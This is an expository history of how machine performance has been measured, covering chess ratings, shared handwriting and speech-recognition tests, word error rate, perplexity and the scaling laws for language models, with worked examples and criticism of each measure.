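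In 1950, an educated person could still reasonably guess that a strong chess player was clever, because a person who plays well also has all the ordinary human abilities. A program can play well without them. The limited evidence linking chess to intelligence came entirely from people, and nobody had shown that the link held for anything else.

### What the rating did measure

Defenders of the rating can say that it was not to blame for any of this, because it was supposed to measure strength at chess and it did. There is good evidence that it did, some of it from outside the rating system. Regan used chess programs to judge the moves of human players in games from 2010 to 2019, and measured how far the moves at each rating level fell short of the program's best choice. The shortfall shrinks almost linearly as ratings rise, with an R² of 0.986, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Each point on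 his graph averages many moves, so individuals would scatter more widely. Using a similar method, he and Guy Haworth found little or no inflation in FIDE ratings between 1976 and 2009.

Another of Regan's measures, the share of moves that match the program's first choice, rose with rating along a curve in those years. In games played after FIDE's 2024 correction, it rose in a straight line, although the line for the first measure then bent slightly for players below 1800. Unlike Terman, who had overruled the teachers who disagreed with his scale, Regan seriously considered that the ratings might be wrong when they did not match his check, which uses moves rather than results.

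So the defence succeeds for people, and for programs such as Mac Hack that played people regularly. It is weaker for Deep Blue, which never entered the pool, and weaker still for today's programs. At the start of 2025 the best chess programs, or *engines*, had ratings above 3600, according to the University at Buffalo notes. The highest FIDE rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. If both numbers belonged to one scale, the engine should score about 98% against Carlsen at his peak. Nobody doubts that the engine would win, but the ratings on lists such as CCRL come from engines playing one another on standard hardware, and those games do not establish how the engine scale relates to FIDE's. A rating of 3600 measures an engine's strength relative to other engines, at a given speed of play and on a given computer.

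The choice of opening positions also affects engine ratings. White starts with a small advantage, and a strong enough engine can probably draw with White against any opponent. If it draws every game with White against a perfect player and loses every game with Black, it scores 25%, which the rating formula converts into a deficit of 191 points. The perfect player could therefore never lead it by more than 191 points. To tell the best engines apart, testers have to start games from positions in which one side is already close to losing.

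## Shared tests in speech recognition

Stephen Coles wrote in 1994 that speech had no ready-made scale like the one in chess. By then American speech researchers had been comparing their systems on a common scale for several years. They had built it themselves because a government funder insisted. An earlier shared test, for handwriting, had no such funder, and by the late 1980s few people remembered it.

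### Fifty people's handwriting

In 1959, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs, part of the telephone company AT&T, built a scanner for comparing methods of recognising handwritten characters. Fifty people each wrote out the 26 capital letters and ten digits, producing 1,800 characters. The scanner turned each character into a 12-by-12 grid of black and white squares, which the researchers stored on punch cards. Until then, Orr and Kang explain in *AI as a Sport* (2024), only a method's inventors had tested it, so researchers could not agree on which methods were better.

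Woody Bledsoe and Iben Browning reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky repeated it on their own data, it recognised 19.6%. Bledsoe had expected much better and asked for the cards, which Highleyman sent him. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, Bledsoe then trained his method on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten. He may have been the first to divide data this way. After some tuning, the method got about 40% right. Bledsoe thought the data set was too small and that good performance might take a thousand alphabets.

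One method now had three accuracy figures. The handwriting, the amount of training and the skill of whoever tuned it could all affect the result, so none of the figures measured the method alone. Sharing the data at least holds the handwriting constant. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation used Bledsoe's division of the characters and got 41.7% wrong, compared with about 60% for Bledsoe, and a team at the Stanford Research Institute later got 31.7% wrong. The Stanford team also tested people, who misread 15.7% of the characters. This early *human baseline*, a score from people on the same test, suggested that many of the characters were hard for anyone to read. The team asked for finer scans and much more data.

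In 1963 Highleyman, who had left the field by then, offered a copy of his data to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. He called the data an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard", and wrote that a formal standard ought to be better thought out. Orr and Kang see this as the moment when a research community formed around a shared data set and began to overlook its inventor's caveats. According to the textbook, fewer than twenty copies may ever have existed, which suggests that the community was small. No budgets depended on the score, and nobody scheduled the next comparison.

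### Pierce's letter

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the journal of the Acoustical Society of America. Pierce had supervised the team that developed the transistor and chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding research on machine translation. In the letter, he compared speech recognition's attraction for funders to that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline", and went on, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." The linguist Mark Liberman quotes the letter at length in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of a pioneer of speech recognition.

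Pierce had two arguments behind the insults. The first was that people do not hear every word distinctly, but fill in the rest from what they know. In Furui's summary of the letter, *Whither Speech Recognition?* (2015), a native speaker of English on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine able to take general dictation would need the intelligence and linguistic knowledge of a native speaker.

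He also criticized how researchers worked. A typical researcher, he wrote, built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody gained any "simple, clear, sure knowledge". He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". This criticism could be true even if dictation was possible. If two groups test different systems on different recordings, nobody can tell from the results which idea was better, as Bledsoe had found with handwriting.

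Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for several years. Furui recalls that it resumed when Itakura, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, came on secondment. Liberman writes that most other American groups either left the field or kept to very limited problems, such as recognising a few isolated words from one familiar speaker. He probably overstates the letter's effect. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for a large speech project from 1971 to 1976, and *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019), a talk on the history of the field, notes that IBM started its own group only two years after Pierce wrote. The long gap in government funding came after the ARPA project ended. But when speech researchers next needed a sponsor, they had to answer people who remembered what Pierce had said.

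### What Charles Wayne arranged

In 1986 Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the same Pentagon agency, by then called DARPA, started a new speech programme. He gave every participating group the same recordings and transcripts to train on, then tested the groups on recordings they had not seen. Everyone knew the scoring method in advance, and a computer could calculate the scores. The tests were held regularly, and each group could see the others' results. The US standards bureau, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, prepared the tests, so researchers did not mark their own work. This arrangement is now known as the *common task framework*.

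The framework addressed Pierce's complaints directly. A system can do perfectly on familiar recordings by memorising them, so a group that chose its own examples could impress a visitor with a worthless system. Hidden recordings made such deceit difficult. A fixed scoring method also let a funder compare this year's results with last year's without trusting anyone's description of the work. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, think that no other sort of programme could have obtained funding in America at the time. That is hard to prove, but it fits Porter's account of the Army engineers, who adopted standard calculations once outsiders stopped taking their word.

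Jelinek's group at IBM had already been comparing algorithms on fixed training and test sets since the 1970s, which may be why *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) dates the framework to that decade. Jelinek had also tried to save money by sharing the cost of dictionaries and text collections with outsiders. Wayne turned one laboratory's practice into a contest between laboratories. He also rejected the approach that Pierce's generation preferred, which was to fund basic science and postpone the engineering until the science was ready.

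The developers of a shared test had to choose whose speech to record. TIMIT, a collection funded by the programme and first released on CD-ROM in December 1988, contains about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read ten sentences. One of the sentences was "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year." According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, the speakers were mainly employees of the Dallas-based company Texas Instruments. About 70% were men, 92% were white, and 26 of the 630 were Black. The developers recorded a few people with foreign accents but left them off the disc.

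A single average can hide a failure on a group that small. Suppose a system gets 5% of words wrong for everyone except those 26 speakers, and 30% wrong for them. Its overall error rate is about 6%, so it ranks above a system that gets 7% of words wrong for everyone.

### Counting the wrong words

The usual score for a speech recogniser is its *word error rate*. A person first writes down what the speaker said. A program then lines up the machine's transcript with the human one, in whichever way gives the fewest errors, and counts three kinds of mistake:

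word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words in place of the right ones), D is the number of deletions (spoken words the machine left out), I is the number of insertions (extra words), and N is the number of words spoken.

Suppose a doctor says, "Do not give the patient more than two tablets a day," and the machine transcribes this as, "Do give the patient more than ten tablets in a day." It has deleted "not", substituted "ten" for "two" and inserted "in". That is three errors in eleven spoken words, an error rate of 27%.

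A second machine writes, "Do not give a patient more than two tablet per day." It also scores 27%, with three substitutions. Anyone could follow this transcript safely, though following the first could kill someone. The scores match because word error rate counts the missing "not" and the stray "in" equally, as one error each.

The error rate can also exceed 100%, because inserted words count as errors but the total is divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "recognise speech" and the machine writes "wreck a nice beach", it has made two substitutions and two insertions for two spoken words, an error rate of 200%.

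Counting all words equally is crude, but it takes little work, and two laboratories that follow the same rules will get the same number. If a score gave "not" more weight than "in", someone would have to decide how much more, for every word and every purpose, and the funder would be back to relying on expert judgement. Equal counting also works tolerably well for many purposes, since a system that gets fewer words wrong will usually get fewer important ones wrong.

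Some researchers wanted the goal to be understanding speech rather than transcribing it. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), from Bell Labs, separates transcription, which turns speech into text "without regard for meaning", from understanding, which means answering the speaker's question or carrying out the command. It calls the uses of pure transcription "rather artificial" and expresses doubt that a machine could transcribe well without some understanding. Pierce had said much the same. Word error rate can't settle whether good transcription requires understanding, because it depends only on the words the machine produces.

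### From twice a year to every hour

Few people liked Wayne's programme at first. Sceptical engineers repeated Pierce's joke, telling Wayne that no amount of measurement would turn water into gasoline. Researchers complained that the constant tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten (as Liberman recalls) or first grade (in the version Orr and Kang quote).

Researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year later began to test themselves every hour, according to a recollection by the computer scientist Kenneth Church reprinted in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. Some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA money. In a 2015 talk that Campolo quotes, Liberman compared the work to a gambling game and called the repeated cycles of training and testing "addictive".

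This is reactivity, as with the law schools and their rankings, except that the researchers being measured came to want the scores for themselves. With an automatic score, a researcher can find out within minutes whether an idea worked, which previously might have required building a whole system and then arguing about it.

A shared test also makes very small improvements visible. Suppose a new technique removes 5% of a system's errors, cutting the error rate from 20% to 19%. Nobody would notice that in a demonstration, but on a test of 10,000 words it means 1,900 errors instead of 2,000. Twenty such improvements in a row would reduce the rate to about 7%. Liberman thinks this is broadly what happened over several decades. Many small gains accumulated, without any major breakthrough, until speech recognition was "quite workable in many applications", which few well-informed people had expected.

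A researcher who tests hourly can try a thousand variations and keep whichever scores best, but will then be selecting partly for luck. Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who had both worked on Highleyman's characters at Stanford, warned about this "training on the testing data" in their 1973 textbook. The laboratories ran the hourly tests on recordings they had set aside for the purpose. The official test used different recordings, on which a system that had merely been lucky would do worse. This safeguard depends on somebody outside the laboratory holding back fresh material, and nobody did that for Highleyman's twenty or so punch-card sets.

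### Whether the tests caused the progress

The statistician David Donoho makes the largest claim for the common task framework (CTF). In a 2017 paper that Campolo quotes, he wrote that the fields in which machine learning had succeeded were "essentially those fields where CTF has been applied systematically". In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he argued more broadly that some fields now advance dramatically faster than before because they have reached *frictionless reproducibility*. Researchers there share data and code and compete on common challenges, so anyone can rerun a rival's work and try to improve it. Donoho offers this as an alternative to the idea that AI is approaching a "singularity".

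Speech recognition supports his argument, because research on the same problem went badly before the framework and well after it. But over those years computers also became much faster and recordings more plentiful. The wider pattern may also reflect which problems suit a common task. They need plenty of examples and a right answer that a computer can check, and such problems may be easier for machine learning anyway. The history of Highleyman's data suggests that sharing data has little effect by itself. The researchers who used it reduced the error rate, but there were few of them, and they ran out of data.

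People who took part in the DARPA programme are nearly unanimous that the tests helped, and the way small improvements add up shows how they could have, but nobody knows how much of the progress came from the tests. Liberman is not a neutral witness, because he founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes data sets for this kind of work. In *Automatic language and information processing* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones reported the claim that DARPA's evaluations had significantly raised performance, but cautioned that these laboratory tests rested on very strong assumptions.

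Campolo is less interested in whether scores rose than in what researchers stopped arguing about. AI researchers have always argued, including those working on speech. Liberman recalls suggesting in the late 1970s that Church, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attach probabilities to his grammar rules. Church answered with a professor's maxim, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." Under the framework, researchers who favored grammar and those who favored statistics could submit transcripts to the same test. The error rate could show which system transcribed better, but not whose account of language was correct. Campolo suggests that researchers who all accept a score can set such questions aside indefinitely.

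Campolo also hypothesizes that benchmarks fix attention on the present. Researchers aim to beat the "state of the art", meaning today's best score, and when a test becomes too easy they make a harder one. If he is right, they will struggle to find support for a method that needs years of poor results before it works well. Liberman's history is partial evidence against this, because decades of short-sighted steps did produce a lot of progress. But such a history covers the methods that survived, and would leave out a better one that researchers abandoned because it scored slightly too low.

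Orr and Kang compare a standard data set to the standard lines on a basketball court. The lines make a win in Toronto comparable to a win in New Orleans, and the data set makes results from different laboratories comparable. Their clearest example of what can go wrong is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 the film-rental company offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own. A team reached the target in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms. Netflix awarded the prize but never used the winning system, because the added accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then the company was also streaming films and could see what people watched, so predicted star ratings mattered less.

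The sporting comparison fits Netflix better than DARPA's early tests, which existed to reassure a sponsor. The same habits spread well beyond speech. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began putting data sets online so that machine learning researchers could compare results. At a conference in 1995, Lorenza Saitta complained that Aha's collection let people publish dull papers about slight variations on existing algorithms. Liberman admired small steps of this kind, but they add up only if later researchers build on them, and a paper written to claim a slightly higher score may give other researchers no reason to do so.

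### What people concluded from the falling curves

A simple chart of the results showed error rates falling towards zero over the years. Liberman thinks this proof of gradual progress may have been the framework's most important product. It justified steady funding for decades, even when the technology had no widely used application. DARPA went on to pay for similar work on text retrieval, summarisation and machine translation, the field that Pierce's committee had shut down. Its officials had come to believe, as few sponsors had in 1975, that they could buy progress on language at a fairly predictable rate if they could define a task and a way to score it.

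Pierce had taught that engineering must wait for science, but many researchers concluded from the curves that it need not. Liberman even hoped that engineers' tools would help scientists study language. By 2010, speech and language researchers took the framework for granted and used it even when no funder asked them to.

It was easy to forget that each curve described results on particular recordings. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, reported "remarkable progress" over the previous ten years and said many useful applications were now possible, but machines remained significantly worse than people. They coped reasonably well with careful speakers in fairly quiet places, when conditions were close to those of the training recordings. Even minor noise could make them much worse, and a person would still have easily outperformed them on Pierce's noisy train.

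Wayne had introduced the scores to protect sponsors from exaggeration. In *Emerging Trends* (2022), Church and Valia Kordoni warned that the pursuit of top scores could itself lead to claims of superhuman performance, then unrealistic expectations, and finally another collapse in funding.

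## Perplexity

A low word error rate is impressive only if the task was hard. In the 1970s two American speech projects measured how hard their tasks were in different ways, and one coined the term *perplexity* in reply to the other. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a listener has to choose among at each point in a sentence. Researchers now use it mainly to judge *language models*, programs that assign a probability to every word that might come next. Companies build chatbots from language models, and the steady fall in perplexity helped persuade them that AI would keep improving if they spent more on it.

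### IBM and the branching factor

The written goals of ARPA's speech project required a system to accept continuous speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. The system could rely on an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which words may follow which. This left a loophole, because a strict enough grammar makes any vocabulary easy to recognize. If the grammar allows only one next word, the system can identify it without analyzing the sound.

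The project's researchers measured how strict a grammar was by its *branching factor*, the average number of words that could come next. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues reproduce a comparison of the final systems in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, misunderstood 5% of sentences on a task with a branching factor of 33. HWIM, another system, misunderstood 56%, but on a task with a branching factor of 196. Erman and colleagues conceded that there was "no agreed-upon method" for working out how much of the gap came from the harder task.

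IBM started its own speech group in early 1972, and Frederick Jelinek led it from that summer. According to Jelinek's 2009 lecture *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, IBM formed the group because it worried that computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing. The historian Xiaochang Li emphasizes this motive. According to *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines*, Green's (2026) review of Li's book, IBM adopted methods that needed large amounts of text before such text existed in computer-readable form, and so helped create the demand for it.

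IBM's first task also had an artificial grammar, called New Raleigh, with 250 words. It produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Jelinek had trained in information theory, the mathematics of communication, and measured the task's difficulty by its *entropy*, or average uncertainty, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. ARPA's researchers were counting words, so IBM converted its bits into a number of words, called perplexity, by raising 2 to the power of the entropy. Jelinek recalled that the group made the change because its rivals had introduced the "false measure" of branching factor.

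Perplexity and mean branching factor diverge when some points in a sentence offer far more choice than others. Suppose a grammar alternates between two states. In the first, only one word can come next, and in the second, 19 words can, all equally likely. The mean branching factor is 10. The entropy is zero bits in the first state and 4.25 in the second, which averages 2.12 bits, so the perplexity is 2 to the power 2.12, or about 4.4. Counting the possible ten-word sentences shows why the lower number is right. Each sentence passes through each state five times, so the grammar allows 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, sentences, whereas a free choice among ten words at every step would allow ten billion.

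Perplexity also depends on how often people use each word. If speakers in the second state choose the same word nine times out of ten, and choose equally among the other 18 the rest of the time, the perplexity falls to about 1.4 while the branching factor stays at 10.

Jelinek and colleagues presented the new measure, perplexity, to the Acoustical Society of America in 1977, with figures for three tasks. These included AIX05, the document-retrieval language that Carnegie Mellon had used for ARPA, and Lasers, one of IBM's own tasks.

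| Task language | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Raleigh | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 |
| Carnegie Mellon AIX05 | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 |
| IBM Lasers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 |

Measured by vocabulary or branching factor, ARPA's task was several times harder than IBM's Raleigh task, but measured by perplexity it was slightly easier. The researchers who reached this conclusion stood to gain from it, but they also tested it. Bahl and colleagues at IBM later ran one of their recognisers on both languages, and it got 5% of the sentences wrong in IBM's New Raleigh language and 1% in ARPA's AIX05. This matches the ranking by perplexity and reverses the ranking by the other two measures. The test covered only two languages, but its result could have contradicted the researchers' conclusion.

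ARPA's side had noticed the problem as well. In one experiment Hearsay-II misunderstood 11.8% of sentences when the test sentences allowed an average of 36 next words, and 20.6% when they allowed only 17. Erman and colleagues explained that a language can have a high average because of a few points with a great deal of choice, and be easy everywhere else. (The experiment used 34 sentences, so those percentages stand for four mistakes and seven.)

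### Seven against two

In the 2009 lecture, Jelinek compared a perplexity of about 7 for New Raleigh with 2 for ARPA's "Resource Management" grammar. Both the figure of 2 and the grammar's name conflict with records from the time. Jelinek's sample sentences, such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?", come from a collection that DARPA introduced in the late 1980s under Charles Wayne's programme, whereas the best ARPA systems of 1976 answered questions about documents.

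Jelinek almost certainly meant AIX05. The IBM paper that tested both languages lists New Raleigh at 2.86 bits per word, a perplexity of 7.27, and AIX05 at 2.18 bits per word, a perplexity of 4.53. He most likely remembered the perplexity of his own task and the entropy of his rival's. IBM's task, New Raleigh, was still harder, but by less than he remembered.

Even for an artificial language, perplexity depends on a choice of probabilities, because the grammar fixes only which words may come next. The published perplexity of AIX05 fell from 6.41 to 4.53 in a later paper, and that of New Raleigh fell from 7.74 to 7.27. Jelinek and colleagues pointed out in 1977 that any such grammar has one assignment of probabilities that maximizes entropy. If they used that assignment for their table and the later paper used simpler probabilities, both figures would drop.

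The choice of grammar greatly affected error rates on the later Resource Management collection. Rohlicek, Roucos and colleagues (1988) tested one recogniser on it with two grammars and with none. With a grammar of perplexity 9, the recogniser got 1.4% of words wrong. With a *word-pair* grammar, which lists the words that may follow each word, the perplexity was 62 and the error rate was 7.5%. With no grammar, the perplexity was 1,000 and the error rate was 32.4%.

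DARPA's researchers deliberately adjusted the test's difficulty. By 1989 systems were doing so well with the word-pair grammar that small improvements no longer showed up on a test of reasonable size. In *A Simple Statistical Class Grammar for Measuring Speech Recognition Performance*, Derr and Schwartz proposed a new grammar that sorted words into classes, such as ship names. Its perplexity was 62 with 168 classes and 203 with 50. They recommended it partly because a harder test would "extend the life" of the task.

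Writers soon left out these details. *Performance vs. Perplexity*, a later summary of speech tasks, gives Resource Management a perplexity of 60 without naming a grammar, as if the number were a property of the recordings. The same summary warns that perplexity is not the best measure of difficulty, and its figures support this. Systems got about 15% of words wrong on read newspaper text with a perplexity of 200 to 250, but about 30% on conversation with a lower perplexity of 100 to 150. Perplexity does not account for mumbling or for words that sound alike. Jelinek and colleagues had written in 1977 that their measure "too has certain weaknesses".

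### Surprise, word by word

Researchers now calculate perplexity from a model's predictions on a real text. Suppose a model reads "The dog chased squirrels" one word at a time. Before each word, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and the four actual words get probabilities of 1/4, 1/128, 1/16 and 1/8. The *surprise* of a word is the number of times one must halve 1 to reach its probability, so the four surprises are 2, 7, 4 and 3 bits. Their average, 4 bits, is the *cross-entropy*, and the perplexity is 2 to the power 4, or 16. The model would have the same perplexity if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words at every step.

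For a text of N words, the formulas are

cross-entropy H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(word | the words before it)

perplexity = 2^H

Researchers who train neural networks call the cross-entropy the *loss*, and they usually measure it in *nats*, which use natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits. The perplexity is the same with either unit.

A single word that the model considers very unlikely can greatly raise the perplexity of a sentence. If the model had given "squirrels" a probability of one in a million, the word's surprise would have been about 20 bits and the sentence's perplexity about 300. If it had given the word zero probability, the perplexity would have been infinite. A model therefore has to assign some probability to every word, including words that never appeared in that position in its training data.

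### From the task to the model

Around 1978, IBM's group moved from artificial grammars to sentences from the company's internal correspondence, with a 5,000-word vocabulary. Nobody knew the true probabilities of English. One of IBM's linguists had said he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did. The group instead used a *trigram* model, which estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it by counting how often each three-word sequence occurs in a large body of text.

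From then on a perplexity described a model and a text together. Researchers could hold the model fixed to find which text was harder to predict, or hold the text fixed to find which model predicted better. The arithmetic is the same, so they could go from comparing texts to comparing models without redefining the measure. By 1997 *Formal definition*, a page of the EAGLES handbook on spoken language systems, was recommending perplexity on a test text as the more useful quantity for practical comparisons. Perplexity needed only the text, although the page added that, "strictly speaking", judging a language model would take a whole recognition experiment.

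*An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992), by another IBM team, turned this use into a contest. The team trained a trigram model on 583 million words, including news reports, Canadian parliamentary debates, Sherlock Holmes stories and depositions from a court case involving IBM. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, about a million words from 500 documents printed in 1961, and reported a cross-entropy of 1.75 bits per character. They proposed the corpus as a standard because it was well known and easy to get. They called their paper a "gauntlet" and hoped it would "unleash a fury of competitive energy".

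Brown and colleagues described cross-entropy as a "natural quantitative measure" of a model's predictive power. "Natural" is a fair description, because cross-entropy also measures compression. Their model's cross-entropy of 1.75 bits per character is the space each character would take up if a computer used the model to compress the corpus. A standard Unix compression program needed 4.43 bits. A model's cross-entropy also cannot be lower than the true entropy of the source, so even a crude model gives an upper bound on the entropy of English.

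The measured entropy is that of whatever text the researcher picked, and the Brown Corpus is American prose from one year. Brown and colleagues thought the trigram idea "almost moronic" as linguistics, since it ignores meaning and uses only three words at a time. Their model nevertheless became the baseline for others to beat.

"An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English" scored characters rather than words so that competitors would not have to agree on a vocabulary. It reported a cross-entropy of 1.75 bits per character, which is a perplexity of about 3.4 per character. The test corpus has nearly six characters per word, counting spaces, so the same result is a perplexity of about 1,250 per word.

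### Whether lower perplexity meant fewer errors

Brown and colleagues wrote that models with lower cross-entropy "lead directly to better performance" in speech recognition, translation and spelling correction. Speech researchers could check this against word error rates. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes one recogniser that was tested on newspaper sentences with several language models. The error rate fell as the model's entropy fell, almost in a straight line after a standard transformation.

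In *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models* (1998), Stanley Chen, Douglas Beeferman and Ronald Rosenfeld built more than thirty language models and compared each one's perplexity with the errors of a speech recogniser that used it. Perplexity tracked errors very closely among trigram-family models trained on the same kind of text as the test. The agreement weakened when they added other kinds of models, and they concluded that perplexity could not replace a test with a real recogniser. *Towards an Improved Performance Measure for Language Models* (Ueberla, 1997) had already proposed an alternative that followed recognition accuracy more closely.

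A speech recogniser has to choose between candidates that sound alike, so it matters whether the model gives "two" a higher probability than "ten" in a doctor's instructions. Perplexity, however, depends only on the probability of the correct word. A model can raise that probability by lowering the probability of words that the recogniser would never have confused with it, which improves perplexity without correcting any errors.

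Despite these limits, the field kept using perplexity because it took little computation and allowed laboratories without their own recogniser to publish results. Rosenfeld (2000), a survey of two decades of language modelling, discussed perplexity under the heading "Measures of progress". Rosenfeld had helped show the measure's limits two years earlier, but the survey accurately described what the field used.

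### Newspapers and neural networks

The contest that Brown and colleagues wanted later took place on a different text. From about 2010, researchers compared neural language models on a version of the Penn Treebank, roughly a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Preparation of the text removed capital letters and punctuation, changed every number to the letter N, and replaced every word outside a 10,000-word vocabulary with a marker for unknown words. A good older model that counted sequences of five words had a perplexity of about 141. In 2014 a neural network reached 78, and in 2017 another reached 57.

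Tables of perplexity scores made neural networks easy to compare, but careful tuning could also lower a network's score. In 2017 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom tuned older network designs as thoroughly as newer ones and found that a standard design from the 1990s beat the newer ones. Tuning had made a similar difference with Highleyman's handwritten characters.

WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles released in 2016, kept punctuation and capitals, and one version had more than 100 million words. The makers of a third collection, the One Billion Word benchmark, begin their note on scoring by promising "crystal clear clarity" about how they calculate perplexity (*README.perplexity and such*). They needed to be clear because laboratories that treat unknown words or the ends of sentences differently get different perplexities from the same predictions.

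OpenAI ran into these conventions in 2019 when it tested GPT-2 on the standard data sets. The model had been trained on ordinary web pages and not on those data sets, whose oddly spaced punctuation and unknown-word markers were unlike the text it had learnt from. Undoing some of this formatting before the test lowered its perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, with no change to the model. GPT-2 still set records on seven of the eight data sets. The exception was One Billion Word, whose makers had shuffled the sentences, so GPT-2 gained nothing from its ability to use context from earlier sentences.

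Neural networks also made perplexity a training target. Researchers build a trigram model by counting word sequences and calculate its perplexity afterwards, but they train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. Testing on text held back from training gives real protection against the distortion that Goodhart's law predicts when a measure becomes a target, as hidden recordings did in speech recognition.

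### The scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many networks of different sizes and plotted the loss of each on held-back text. On charts with logarithmic axes, the points lay close to straight lines, some of which covered a ten-million-fold range. When nothing else limited a model, its loss was proportional to *training compute*, the total arithmetic used in training, raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times cut it by about 21%.

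Chess researchers had plotted a similar line against time in the 1990s, but Kaplan and colleagues plotted theirs against something a company could buy.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss in nats per *token*, a word or piece of a word. N is the number of *parameters*, the network's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The first term, E, is constant, the second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows.

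The formula can guide how to divide compute between model size and training text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. The same compute could instead train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times the text, for a loss of 1.94. DeepMind built this smaller model, Chinchilla, which scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad examination, compared with Gopher's 60%. Following the formula therefore produced a better model, and a 3% difference in loss accompanied a large difference in examination scores.

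Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted the constant E as the entropy of natural text, the part of it that no one could predict. Their reasoning relies on the inequality that Brown and colleagues used, under which no predictor's cross-entropy can be lower than the entropy of the text. For a model with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, the second and third terms vanish, leaving only E. If such a model would be a perfect predictor, E must equal the entropy of the text.

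E, the estimated floor for the loss, is a fitted constant. Nobody has trained an unlimited model, so E comes from extending a curve well beyond the data, and it applies to DeepMind's mixture of text and its way of cutting that text into tokens. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data from a chart in the paper, fitted the formula again and got an E of 1.82. The new fit reduced the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor from about 0.25 to about 0.16, so the apparent room for improvement shrank by more than a third without any change to the models.

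### Buying a lower loss

Large training runs are expensive, and scaling laws let a company estimate part of the result beforehand. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes using runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute to predict the model's final loss on a private collection of computer code. The prediction was accurate. Such predictions are useful to engineers because a loss that drifts above the predicted curve is a sign that something has gone wrong.

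The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 concern loss on text, but investors and executives drew a broader conclusion about intelligence. In *Three Observations*, an essay from February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He added that it appeared that "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains".

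Charles Wayne's falling error curves had reassured a sponsor in much the same way, and for speech recognition that confidence proved justified. It is harder to say how much the loss curves contributed to AI spending. Companies also had paying customers and feared their competitors, and Altman had a strong incentive to present the curves to investors as a law of nature. The improvement is predictable, but each further 11% reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute as the one before, and the formula doesn't predict what anyone will be able to do with the better model.

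### From loss to abilities

There is a good argument that predicting text well requires real ability. To predict the last line of a detective story, a reader has to work out who did it. But loss is averaged over every token, and most tokens are easy. A model might write out a 1,000-token calculation, giving the right token 99% probability in 999 places and 0.1% in the one place where a minus sign matters. Its perplexity would be a nearly perfect 1.02 even though its answer was wrong.

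In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models that copy strings of zeros and ones. They proved that if a model copies one endlessly long string with complete confidence, there are other strings that it copies wrongly with a loss as close to zero as one likes. The proof covers a broad class of *Transformers*, the network design behind most language models. It relies on the fact that changing one digit in a very long string hardly alters the model's predictions. The model therefore repeats the familiar string, and its one mistake barely affects the average loss. They saw the same tendency in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, when they compared a row of zeros with a row of zeros ending in a one, although its results were noisier.

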